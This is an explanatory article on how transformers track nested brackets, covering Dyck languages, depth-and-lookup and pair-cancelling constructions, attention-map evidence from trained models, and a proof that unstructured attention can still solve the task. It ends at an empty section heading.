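# How transformers track nested brackets: attention analysis and causal intervention

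## What must a model keep track of to close nested brackets?

Strings of nested brackets are a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations trained neural networks perform. The network, usually a transformer (the architecture behind current large language models), receives the start of a string and must produce a bracket that can come next. After `([{`, for example, `)` or `]` would be wrong because `{` was opened last and hasn't been closed.

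Bracket matching is a useful task to study because a few lines of code can solve it and compute every intermediate quantity, such as how many brackets are open and which one opened last, at every position. Researchers can then compare this known algorithm with the model's internals. Ordinary English has no such reference, so an account of how a model handles it is hard to check. Even with brackets, a model may predict the right one by another method, and it may carry a quantity from the textbook algorithm that has no effect on its predictions. Much of the debate is about attention patterns, which show where in the string a part of the transformer reads from. They are easy to plot, and in some trained models they look very much like the textbook algorithm, but researchers disagree about whether this resemblance is enough for an explanation.

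### Dyck languages and the stack

A Dyck language consists of all strings in which every opening bracket is paired with a later closing bracket of the same type and no two pairs cross. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, illustrate this with `[()]`, which is valid, and `([)]`, which is not. Defined recursively, a valid string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a valid string, the matching closing bracket and another valid string, in that order.

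Depth is the number of brackets still open after a given token, or the number of openers so far minus the number of closers. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, limit depth to at most D and call the resulting language Dyck-(k, D), where k is the number of bracket types.

The textbook parser uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes the top item when it reaches a closing bracket. If the two brackets differ in type, or the stack was already empty, the string is invalid. The top of the stack is the most recent unmatched opening bracket. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) illustrates depth with the string `([{}])`. The parse in Dyck-(3, 3) runs as follows.

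| Token read | Stack afterwards (top at the right) | Depth | Legal next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | any opener, or `)` |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 | any opener, or `]` |
| `{` | `( [ {` | 3 | only `}` |
| `}` | `( [` | 2 | any opener, or `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | any opener, or `)` |
| `)` | empty | 0 | any opener, or the end of the string |

The stack alone determines the last column. An opener is legal as long as the depth is below D, the only legal closer is the one that matches the top of the stack, and the string may end only at depth 0. The stack is the same after `([` and after `([{}`, so the legal continuations are the same, even though the first prefix ends in an opener and the second in a closer. A model that solves the task has to allow the same continuations whether or not the prefix contains completed pairs like `{}`.

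A closer removes its matching opener from the stack, so the stack top after a closer is never the opener it matched. In the example, the stack top after `]` is `(`.

With a single bracket type, a model only needs to track depth, the number of brackets still open. A string of round brackets is valid exactly when its depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. With a second type, depth is not enough, as Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) point out in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* The prefixes `([` and `[(` have the same depth and the same number of openers of each type, but if a closing bracket comes next, it must be `]` after the first and `)` after the second. The model therefore has to track the types of all open brackets in order, because the most recent one determines which closer is valid now and the earlier ones determine which are valid later.

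Hewitt and colleagues turned this observation into a lower bound. A model that reads from left to right with a single memory of fixed size must distinguish all k<sup>D</sup> possible full stacks, which takes D log<sub>2</sub> k bits. For Dyck-(20, 10), the language Sharma and colleagues used to train their base models, this means about ten trillion stacks and 43 bits. Storing only the depth, which has eleven possible values, takes four bits.

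A transformer, by contrast, can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to compress the past into one vector. Its problem is less storing the stack than finding its top. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) prove that two layers can do this with vectors whose size grows only with log k. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) report that one layer cannot, unless its size grows almost in proportion to the length of the string. Two-layer models are therefore the natural minimum to study, and most of the small-model experiments use them.

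Brackets matter outside formal language theory because natural language and program code also nest. In "the dog that the children feed barks", the pair *dog … barks* encloses the pair *children … feed*, and each verb has to agree with its own noun. Program code nests in the same way, often with literal brackets. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language (roughly, every language that a recursive grammar of the kind above can generate) can be produced from some Dyck language by filtering it with a finite-state rule and relabelling the symbols. The limit on depth makes the abstraction more like real text. Clauses rarely nest more than three deep in natural language, as Hewitt and colleagues note, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar skew toward shallow nesting in real Python functions. Experimental strings often nest much deeper and lack the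 word meanings that help with English, so they isolate nesting and leave out most of the rest of syntax.

### Predicting a bracket and judging a string

Researchers set models two tasks on these strings. The first is language modeling, in which the model outputs a probability for each possible next token after every token. Yao and colleagues call this generation and say a model succeeds only if, for some threshold ε above zero, the valid strings are exactly those in which every token receives a probability of at least ε. Ebrahimi and colleagues use a variant in which the model names the whole set of legal next brackets. After `[()]([` the correct set is `(`, `[` and `]`, and a string counts as solved only if the model gets the set right at every position.

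The other task is classification, also called recognition, in which the model reads the whole string and labels it balanced or unbalanced. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this version with three bracket types and about half the strings unbalanced. Deleting one bracket from a balanced string leaves an odd number of brackets, so a model could detect those cases by length without parsing. The paper reports evidence that its models do not take this shortcut.

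Predicting the next closing bracket requires the type of the stack top at each step, so a researcher knows what to look for and where. A classifier can check for violations throughout the string, in any order, and combine the results at the end without ever computing the type of the stack top. An explanation of how a model does one task therefore may not apply to the other.

### The parts of a transformer

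*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard definitions. A transformer first turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with a self-attention part followed by a feed-forward part (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP). Each part computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to the vector at each position. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

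Self-attention consists of one or more heads working in parallel, and a component is one head or one MLP. The two-layer, one-head models of Sharma and colleagues have four components. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) study the pretrained language model Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. It has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

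Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at the reading position $i$ and the key at a source position $j$ together determine how strongly $i$ reads from $j$, and the value is what $j$ hands over:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

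Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The left-hand formula is the softmax function, which turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. Both sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask prevents a language model from using later tokens. A single weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention edge, and all of a head's weights on a given string make up its attention pattern. The head multiplies $c_i$ by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

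Suppose a head at the fifth token of `([{}])`, the `]`, gives the first token a score of 5 and the other four tokens scores of 0. Softmax then gives the first token a weight of 0.974 and each of the others less than 0.01. This attention is stack-like because nearly all the weight falls on the stack top, `(`. It appears in a heatmap as one bright cell at `(`, but that isn't enough to conclude that the head fetches the bracket type.

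Attention weights alone don't show whether a head passes on the bracket type. The head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, and the weights don't depend on the value matrix. The head passes on the type if the value matrix preserves it, but if the matrix maps every opener to the same vector, the same attention pattern gives later layers only the presence of an opener. The lengths of the value vectors matter too. A position with 2% of the weight contributes as much as one with 98% if its value vector is 49 times as long.

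A head that spreads its attention evenly can still compute something useful. If it attends equally to every token so far, with values of +1 for openers and −1 for closers, its output after `([{}]` is (3 − 2)/5, the depth divided by the position. Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use this quantity in hand-built constructions. The attention pattern therefore shows where a head reads, but the values determine what it copies from there, and later components may use that output, ignore it or cancel it out.

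The MLP operates on each position separately. It applies a linear map, sets the negative numbers in the result to zero (in the common ReLU version), and applies a second linear map. It can combine information the attention heads have copied from other positions, for instance by making `)` more likely when the bracket on top of the stack is round.

Layer normalisation sits between these parts. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The original transformer normalised after each addition to the residual stream, while current models mostly normalise the input to each component. Either way, the effective size of one contribution depends on everything else in the vector. Removing one contribution therefore changes the effective size of the others, which makes it harder to measure a component by removing it.

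A last matrix converts the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### What researchers look at and how they score it

One kind of evidence comes from plotting a head's attention pattern and comparing it with the position of the stack top. Another is decoding, which means fitting a probe, a simple and often linear model, to predict a variable such as depth from the residual stream. The variable is decodable if the probe succeeds on new strings. The third is causal intervention, which means deliberately changing the model's internals, such as by blocking one attention edge, and measuring the effect on the output. Sharma and colleagues build their study on the difference between decoding and causal intervention, since a probe can recover information that has no influence on the prediction.

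Closing-bracket accuracy is how often the model's most probable next token is the correct closer, counting only positions where the next token in the string is a closer. Right after an opener, the top of the stack is the last token, so the model doesn't have to search for the bracket it must close. Sharma and colleagues therefore count only pairs whose opener and closer are at least ten positions apart, and their base models reach 98.2% to 100% on these. Hewitt and colleagues instead compute a separate score for each distance between opener and closer and average the scores, so that many short pairs cannot hide failures on long ones.

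Accuracy can make a pretrained model look much worse at tracking bracket types than it is, because an opener would also be legal at most scored positions. This matters little for small models trained on bracket strings. Wen and colleagues generate their two-type strings with even odds of opening or closing whenever both are possible, so the correct closer has probability 0.5 and each opener 0.25, and a model that has learned these odds always ranks the closer first. A model trained on web text and code has not learned these odds. Ji and colleagues find that Pythia-1B's accuracy is only 0.595 with four bracket types, but 77% of its errors are openers, and when they compare just the four closers, the correct one ranks first at 86% of positions.

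The logit difference avoids the problem by leaving openers out. It is the logit of the correct closer minus the logit of an incorrect one, which Ji and colleagues draw at random and then keep fixed. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, a difference of 4 makes the correct closer about 55 times as probable as the incorrect one, and a difference of 0 makes them equally probable. The logit difference also registers partial damage that accuracy can miss. If an intervention cuts the difference from 4 to 2, the correct closer is still about seven times as probable as the incorrect one, so accuracy may not change. However, the logit difference can stay high while most of the probability goes to openers or to a third type of closer, which is a reason to report both numbers.

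## Which attention patterns should a bracket-matching transformer show, and were they found?

The best argument for studying attention patterns on this task is that researchers can work out what they should look like before examining a trained model. Several published constructions solve the task with hand-set weights, and each attends to particular brackets. If a trained model attends to the same brackets, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a head processing a string of 50 brackets could attend to many others. However, more than one algorithm works, and they don't all produce the same attention pattern.

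### Counting depth, then finding the stack top

Yao and colleagues build a two-layer model. The first layer computes the depth at every position, and the second uses the depths to find the top of the stack. The input at each position contains a code for the bracket type, a bit that is 1 for opening brackets, the position as a fraction of the string's length, and two empty slots for the depth.

One head in the first layer attends evenly and averages +1s for openers and −1s for closers, as in the earlier example, but over a prefix that begins with a start token of value 0. After `([{}` the head averages over five tokens and returns

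$$\frac{0+1+1+1-1}{5}=\frac{2}{5}.$$

Multiplying by the position, 5, gives the depth, 2. The average alone is ambiguous, since a depth of 6 at position 15 also gives 2/5. A similar head can supply the missing information: if its value is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else, it returns 1/5 here and 1/i at position i. (Yao and colleagues give the start token +1, which raises every depth by one but leaves the method the same.)

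The second layer must match positions of equal depth, and a plain number makes a poor key for that. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so a query of 2 would score 2, 4 and 6 against keys of 1, 2 and 3, and the head would always prefer the deepest bracket. The first layer's MLP therefore turns each depth $d$ into a direction in the plane:

$$\mathbf{d}=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),\qquad \theta(d)=\arctan\left(\frac{d}{D+2-d}\right).$$

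The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ. The same step removes the unwanted division by i. The MLP computes d/i and (D + 2 − d)/i, whose ratio doesn't depend on i, and layer normalisation then rescales the pair to a fixed length, leaving only its direction.

In the second layer, the score that reading position $i$ gives to source position $j$ is

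$$s_{ij}=20D^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)+\frac{j}{n}+2\,o_j,$$

where $n$ is the length of the string and $o_j$ is the opener bit. The large first term favours equal depth, the last term favours openers, and the middle term breaks ties in favour of later tokens. The winner is the latest opener at the current depth. This is always the stack top, because any bracket that opened after the stack top sits deeper in the string and has already closed.

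The scores below are for the `}` in `([{}])`, with D = 3 and a length of 8, including the start and end tokens.

| Source token | Depth | Depth match (× 180) | Position | Opener bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 149.8 | 0.125 | 2 | 151.9 |
| `(` | 1 | 169.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 171.8 |
| `[` | 2 | 180 | 0.375 | 2 | **182.4** |
| `{` | 3 | 166.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 168.7 |
| `}` | 2 | 180 | 0.625 | 0 | 180.6 |

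The stack top, `[`, scores 1.75 higher than the `}` itself. With an ordinary softmax, that margin would give `[` about 85% of the weight and `}` nearly all the rest. Yao and colleagues define this head with hard attention, where the highest-scoring position receives all the weight. A softmax head can get arbitrarily close to this if its scores are large enough. For example, multiplying every score in the table by ten would leave `}` with less than a ten-millionth of the weight.

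The head's value vector copies everything stored at the source position, including the bracket type. The second MLP combines the type with the depth to allow exactly the legal next tokens. If the head attends to the start token, no brackets are open and the string may end.

In a model that runs this algorithm, each token should attend evenly to the whole prefix in the first layer and almost entirely to one position in the second. In that second layer, an opener should attend to itself, since it has just become the top of the stack. A closer should attend to the bracket that is on top of the stack after its matching opener is removed, or to the start token if no brackets are left open.

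### Cancelling pairs in rounds

Yao and colleagues also give a construction that doesn't rely on depth. It removes matched pairs from the inside out and needs D + 1 layers. Yang and colleagues adapt it to the smallest interesting case, Dyck-(1, 2), which has one bracket type and a maximum depth of two. In their example, `(())(()())`, the first round marks every `(` that stands directly before a `)`, together with its partner. This leaves `()()` unmarked. The second round marks these brackets, and the model accepts the string because none remain unmarked.

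In the general version, each position stores a "matched" bit and an "error" bit. In every layer, one head attends to the nearest unmatched token on the left and another to the nearest on the right. The MLP then compares each opener with the token on its right and each closer with the token on its left. If the pair is an opener and a closer of the same type, the MLP sets the "matched" bit, and if their types differ, it sets the "error" bit. If both are openers or both are closers, it sets neither bit and leaves the position for a later layer. After D layers, every bracket in a valid string is matched, and a last layer checks for any position that is unmatched or has an error.

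The two constructions differ in what a closing bracket should attend to. In the round-based construction, the `]` in `([{}])` attends to its partner, `[`, in round two. In the depth-based model, it attends to `(`, which is the top of the stack once `]` closes `[`, because that bracket determines what can come next.

The expected attention pattern also depends on the task. To turn the depth-based model into a classifier, Yao and colleagues add a third layer and have each closer attend to an opener at the depth just before the closer. This opener is the one the closer matches, again `[`. A researcher looking for stack-like attention at closers would not find it in this classifier, although the model still works by counting depth and looking up a bracket.

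With a single bracket type, a model can check a string without looking up any particular bracket. Yang and colleagues describe a two-layer classifier in which both layers attend uniformly. The first layer averages +1s for openers and −1s for closers, and its MLP outputs a positive number wherever the average is negative, which happens only if a closer has come too early. The second layer averages these error signals. A string is valid if the final error and the final depth are both zero. Yang and colleagues report that in 2020 experiments by Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal, transformers trained on this language learned to do something similar.

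The table compares what each algorithm predicts at one position.

| Algorithm | Layers | Where the `]` in `([{}])` should attend |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, then lookup, for language modeling | 2 | evenly in the first layer, then `(` |
| Depth, then lookup, for classification | 3 | evenly in the first layer, then `[` |
| Cancelling pairs in rounds | D + 1 | `}` and `)`, then `[` and `)`, then `(` and `)` |
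| Counting, one bracket type only | 2 | evenly in both layers |

In the third row, `[` and `]` are already matched by round three, so the nearest unmatched token to the left of `]` is `(`, the stack top. A single heatmap from that layer would look like the depth-based model's second layer, even though no part of the network has computed depth. The two algorithms do differ in the direction of attention. The rounds method, in this form, needs heads that attend to the right, which the causal mask in a language model prevents. The depth-based construction is therefore the more natural source of predictions for causal models.

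### Why the pattern should break down at great depth

Both constructions assume a limit on depth, which is necessary for hard attention. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads cannot recognise bracket strings of unlimited depth, even with one type of bracket.

The proof uses the fact that a hard-attention head reads from only one position. Hahn fixes a small share of the tokens to draw the attention of the first layer's heads, so that each vector in that layer depends on only a few of the remaining, free tokens. Repeating this for each layer produces a set of strings on which the model's answer depends on at most c free tokens, where c does not grow with the string's length.

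For brackets, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to `(` and the last fifth to `)`. The string can still be balanced or unbalanced, depending on the tokens in between. In a long enough string, the model's output doesn't depend on nearly any of those tokens, so it must be the same for some balanced string and some unbalanced one. The argument requires the opening run of `(`, whose depth grows with the length of the string. No valid string in Dyck-(k, D) contains such a run, so the result doesn't apply to the rounds construction.

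Hahn's result for ordinary softmax attention is weaker and depends on how smoothly the network responds to its input. Changing one token in a thousand barely shifts an average, and a network that cannot magnify small differences will produce almost the same output. Yao and colleagues point out that layer normalisation can magnify these differences by a factor that grows with the string's length. They use this to extend their two-layer model to unlimited nesting depth. The extended model also needs the string's length as an input, and they doubt that training would produce it.

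This suggests that a trained model's stack-like attention should be clean at moderate depth and become less reliable as nesting deepens, because the directions that encode neighbouring depths move closer together. The guaranteed gap between a match and a mismatch, 1/(10D²), falls from about 0.011 at D = 3 to 0.001 at D = 10.

### What trained models showed

Ebrahimi and colleagues published attention maps from trained models about seven months before the depth-based construction appeared. They trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer and about 1.6 million parameters. The training data was 32,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets, with nesting depth limited only by string length. Only one of the two versions of the transformer read a start symbol before each string. They also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, of about the same size.

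All models did well with one bracket type. With more types, the start symbol greatly affected the transformers' accuracy on strings longer than those in training. The table gives the percentage of strings for which a model predicted the correct set of next brackets at every position.

| Model | 2 types, length 76–100 | 2 types, length 102–126 | 4 types, length 76–100 | 4 types, length 102–126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
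| Transformer with start symbol | 93.3 | 58.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| Transformer without it | 14.5 | under 1 | 42.9 | 9.1 |
| LSTM without it | 88.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 60.2 |

The LSTMs did slightly worse on most of these tests with the start symbol. The symbol is useful in a transformer because attention weights must sum to one, and it gives a head that attends to the top of the stack a position to attend to when the stack is empty.

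The second layer's attention maps fit this account. Ebrahimi and colleagues show examples with two and four bracket types in which each token gives nearly all its attention to one position: itself if it is an opener, the last unclosed opener if it is a closer, and the start symbol if nothing is open. One example shows all four heads of a model, and only the third has this pattern.

To go beyond individual examples, they defined a measure called compatibility. They ran a stack parser alongside the model and checked every closer that left at least one bracket open. A string counted as compatible if, for each of these closers, at least one head put its highest weight on the stack top. The models with a start symbol were perfectly compatible at training lengths and remained highly compatible on longer strings. Across lengths from 50 to 100, compatibility and accuracy correlated at about 0.9 or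 higher.

This is good evidence that the pattern is real, because a head that attended at random would almost never pick the right opener at every closer in a 50-token string. Accuracy also fell with depth, roughly as one would expect. With two bracket types, the model with a start symbol dropped from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. Yao and colleagues cite the maps as support for their construction and attribute the loss of the pattern at greater depth to the difficulty of learning a depth code without an upper limit.

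Still, the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the maps came first and Yao and colleagues knew of them. Compatibility also concerns only the second layer, so it doesn't show that the first layer counts depth. It measures whether the stack top receives the most attention, but not how much it receives or what the head copies from there. The high correlation is weak support too, since almost anything that deteriorates with length will correlate with accuracy over the same range.

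The models without a start symbol make it even harder to infer the mechanism from the task. With two bracket types, they were almost perfectly accurate on strings of 40 to 50 tokens, yet their compatibility was close to zero. They may still have had partial stack-like attention, because a single closer that attends elsewhere makes the whole string incompatible. But they evidently didn't need the full pattern to solve strings of familiar length. Their accuracy collapsed on longer strings, which suggests that they had learned a different and more fragile method, but the attention maps don't show what it was.

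Yao and colleagues also trained models, mainly to test whether training can find a solution as small as the one they had built. On Dyck-(8, 10), one-head models with at least two layers closed brackets almost perfectly at training lengths, up to 700 tokens. On strings of up to 1,400 tokens, they stayed that accurate only if they received position as a single number proportional to the token's index, as in the construction. Models with either of the original transformer's two standard position encodings failed to generalise. This supports the idea that two layers and a simple position signal are enough, but the experiments measured only accuracy, and another algorithm with the same requirements could produce the same results.

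### The dispute over attention as explanation

While these papers were being written, language-processing researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain anything. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace started the argument in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks that use one attention layer to pool the words of a text into a single vector, then use that vector to classify the text or answer a question about it. People often presented the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for the network's answer.

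Jain and Wallace argued that an explanation of this kind must be faithful, meaning that it identifies the inputs that actually led to the output. They reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when one deletes the word, and that different weights should lead to a different output. The correlations with other measures were often weak. When they shuffled the weights among the words and left the rest of the network alone, the output often changed little. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that kept the prediction almost the same, and they usually found some.

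Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, without requiring that any single model could produce them. A network computes its attention weights from the same parameters and word vectors that it uses for everything else, so inserting weights by hand shows little about what a trained model could have done. They also argued that finding another explanation doesn't disprove the first, since attention may provide one explanation among several.

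Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with the attention fixed at uniform. On some datasets accuracy barely fell, so tests on those datasets could show little about attention either way. They also trained the same network from different random seeds to measure how much its attention weights normally vary. Finally, they trained complete adversarial models to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while attending differently, and this partly succeeded. But when they transferred the attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately, the original weights were more useful than the adversarial ones. They concluded that the original weights carry information about the relation between words and labels, and that whether this counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible rationale or a faithful account of the computation.

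Bracket strings remove part of this disagreement. The stack top determines the type of the next closing bracket, so a head that attends to it attends to the relevant token by definition. In a film review, nobody knows which words ought to matter, so when two measures of importance correlate poorly, either could be wrong. Stack-like attention is therefore almost automatically a plausible explanation in Wiegreffe and Pinter's sense, but this doesn't settle whether it is faithful.

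The objection about mixed information also applies to a transformer's second layer. In a recurrent network, the vector at a word contains information about its neighbours, so the model may put a high weight on that word to read information about a neighbour. In a transformer's second layer, the vector at `[` can likewise contain whatever the first layer has written there, such as the depth, and the vector at the `}` after it may hold a copy of the type of `[`. The heatmap labels its columns with the input tokens, but the vectors the head reads may contain little information about those tokens.

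Both papers' tests have counterparts for brackets. The more radical test makes attention uniform, and Wen and colleagues later proved that uniform attention can suffice for the task. Sharma and colleagues ran the more direct test by stopping a trained head from reading the top of the stack and checking whether it still closed the bracket.

### Trained models against seven theories

Constructions such as that of Yao and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven general theories of what transformers can do against the performance of trained models, using bracket strings among other tasks. Six of the theories apply to brackets, and they differ in what they assume about attention. In one, every head reads from exactly one position. In another, called C-RASP, information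 can move between positions only by counting how many earlier tokens meet some condition, which a transformer can do with uniform attention.

Altabaa and colleagues used the same task and all-or-nothing scoring of each string as Ebrahimi and colleagues, but also required models to predict where a string may end. In the first experiment, they trained and tested four-layer models on strings of the same length, from 8 to 256 bracket pairs, with up to 65,536 training strings. They counted a length as solved if at least one of five runs got 90% of the strings right. In the second, they trained models on strings of up to 32 pairs and tested them on strings of up to 256, using three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position.

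| Language | Theories that predict success | Tested at training length | Tested on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type, depth at most 4 | 6 of 6 | solved up to 256 pairs | failed before 256 pairs |
| Two types, depth at most 4 | 6 of 6 | solved up to 256 pairs | failed before 256 pairs |
| One type, no depth limit | 3 of 6 | solved up to 64 pairs | one configuration reached 256 pairs |
| Two types, no depth limit | 2 of 6 | solved up to 64 pairs | failed before 256 pairs |

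At training length, the results fit the view that limiting nesting depth makes the task manageable. Models with a fixed number of layers handled long strings with shallow nesting but had trouble once nesting depth could grow with string length. This is what one would expect from Hahn's result, although the strict version of his theorem doesn't cover these models because they use softmax attention.

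Several differences probably explain why the models of Altabaa and colleagues failed on longer strings while those of Yao and colleagues generalised. Altabaa and colleagues tested on strings eight times as long as those in training, while Yao and colleagues stopped at twice the length. None of the nine position encodings Altabaa and colleagues tried was the single number that Yao and colleagues had found necessary. The scoring was also much harsher. If a model closes each bracket correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets only 77% of strings with 256 closing brackets entirely right.

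The exception in the third row came from a model with no position encoding, only a start token, and just one of its five runs succeeded. With one bracket type, counting is enough, and Altabaa and colleagues note that C-RASP has a simple counting program for this language that works at every length. The successful run may have found a similar method, but the result doesn't establish this because it concerns what the model predicts, not how it makes the prediction.

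The same limitation applies more strongly to the first two rows. All six theories predict success on bounded depth, including the one that allows only single-position attention and the one that allows only counting. Altabaa and colleagues give a new proof that counting programs can express Dyck-(k, D) for any fixed number of types and any fixed depth. A model that solves these strings could therefore have second-layer maps with one bright cell per row, or maps with no visible structure.

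## Can a model solve the task with attention patterns that show no structure?

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve Dyck-(k, D) with attention patterns that show no structure. They work out which second-layer patterns are compatible with correct predictions, and the stack-like pattern that Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted is one of very many. A head can put most of its weight on brackets that have already closed, or attend equally to everything, and the model can still close every bracket correctly. This works because a head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, which can cancel each other out.

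### How a closed pair cancels

Take the prefix `([]`. The stack top is `(`, so the only legal closer is `)`. Suppose the second-layer head, reading from `]`, gives the three tokens weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and their value vectors are $\mathbf a$, $\mathbf b$ and $-3\mathbf b$. The head's output is

$$0.2\,\mathbf a+0.6\,\mathbf b+0.2\,(-3\mathbf b)=0.2\,\mathbf a.$$

The closed pair gets 80% of the attention but contributes nothing to the head's output. Layer normalisation then removes the factor of 0.2 on `(`, so the MLP receives the same information as if the head had attended to `(` alone. Someone who saw only the heatmap would see that `[` is brightest and might conclude that the head matches the closing bracket to its opener, as happens in Yao and colleagues' classifier.

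The table compares this head with three others on the same prefix.

| Weights on `(`, `[`, `]` | Value vectors | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | a, b, −b | 0.98a |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | a, b, −b | 0.33a |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | a, b, −3b | 0.2a |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | a, b, −3b | 0.2a − 0.8b |

After normalisation, the first three heads are interchangeable, even though one has a stack-like attention pattern, one attends uniformly and one favours the wrong bracket. The fourth gives `(` as much weight as the third does, but its output consists mostly of what remains from the closed pair. It differs from the other three in how its weights relate to the values, which the heatmap doesn't show because it contains only the weights.

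### What the theorem assumes about the first layer

The main theorem concerns models with what Wen and colleagues call a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. For example, two `[` tokens at depth 2 get the same vector regardless of their positions or what came before them. A real first layer could achieve this by computing depth with uniform attention, as in the construction of Yao and colleagues, and passing on only the bracket's type and depth.

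The second layer computes its queries, keys and values from these vectors, so they too depend only on type and depth. The model then normalises the head's output, adds the vector already stored at the reading position, and passes the sum to an MLP that produces the prediction.

The assumption rules out shortcuts in which the first layer copies the type of the stack top into the vector at a closer, which would make the second layer unnecessary. All information about earlier brackets, except the current depth, has to come through the second layer's attention.

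### Why closed pairs have to cancel

A model of this kind needs cancellation to predict perfectly at every length. The proof's central idea comes from the pumping lemma, a standard tool of formal language theory in which one repeats part of a string many times to find out what a limited machine can store.

The strings `([]` and `{[]` both end in `]` at depth 1, so by assumption the vector at the last position is the same in both. Information about whether the open bracket is round or curly must therefore come from the attention output.

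Now insert m more copies of `[]` after the first bracket of each string. The correct closers are still `)` and `}`. Write $s_{[}$ and $s_{]}$ for the scores that the last position gives to the two brackets of a pair, and $v_{[}$ and $v_{]}$ for their value vectors. Before softmax divides by the total, one pair contributes

$$r=e^{s_{[}}\,v_{[}+e^{s_{]}}\,v_{]}.$$

Every copy contributes the same $r$, because the copies have the same types and depths. The output for the first string is therefore proportional to

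$$e^{s_{(}}\,v_{(}+(m+1)\,r,$$

and the output for the second string has the same form, with the curly bracket's score and value in place of the round one's. Normalisation discards the overall scale, so only the direction of these sums counts. If $r$ is not zero, both directions approach the direction of $r$ as m grows, and the difference between the round and the curly bracket fades away. A continuous MLP will then give nearly the same probabilities for both strings, although one needs `)` and the other `}`. The only escape is $r = 0$.

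The same argument works for a pair of any type at any depth, provided the prefix reaches the depth where the pair must be placed. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, so $r$ only needs to be zero after that subtraction. The theorem also requires each value vector to be nonzero after the subtraction, since a pair whose values are both zero would cancel under any weights.

Even a stack-like head must meet this requirement, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If each closed pair leaves a remainder one thousandth the size of the stack top's contribution, the remainders from a thousand identical pairs add up to match it. Sharper attention lets the head handle more pairs before it fails, but under these assumptions only cancellation prevents the failure.

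### Why the ratio within a pair is fixed

Setting $r$ to zero gives

$$v_{]}=-\rho\,v_{[},\qquad \rho=e^{s_{[}-s_{]}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the weight on the opener divided by the weight on its closer. In the example it is 0.6/0.2, or 3, so the values have to be $\mathbf b$ and $-3\mathbf b$. The value vectors are the same for every position that attends to them, so the ratio must also be the same for every such position.

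The pair still cancels if a later closer attends to it with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.03 and 0.01. Weights of 0.3 and 0.3 would leave $0.3\mathbf b-0.9\mathbf b=-0.6\mathbf b$. A reading position can therefore scale both weights together, but it must keep their ratio at 3:1 for the pair to cancel.

Since scores are products of queries and keys, the requirement becomes a condition on the head's query and key vectors:

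$$(q-q')\cdot(k_{\text{open}}-k_{\text{close}})=0.$$

This is the balance condition, and it must hold for every matching pair of brackets and for the queries $q$ and $q'$ of any two closers that leave at least one bracket open. It need not hold for queries at openers, because an opener is itself the top of the stack and the vector at its position already contains the type that must close next.

The condition doesn't limit how much weight goes to closed pairs, how the head divides that weight among them, or which of the open brackets it favours. Wen and colleagues describe the resulting patterns as nearly random. A balanced pattern keeps one trace of the grammar in its heatmap. The columns of an opener and its closer are proportional across the later rows where the condition applies. But uniform attention makes all columns proportional, including those of brackets that don't match, so proportional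 columns don't identify the pairs.

### Solving the task with uniform attention

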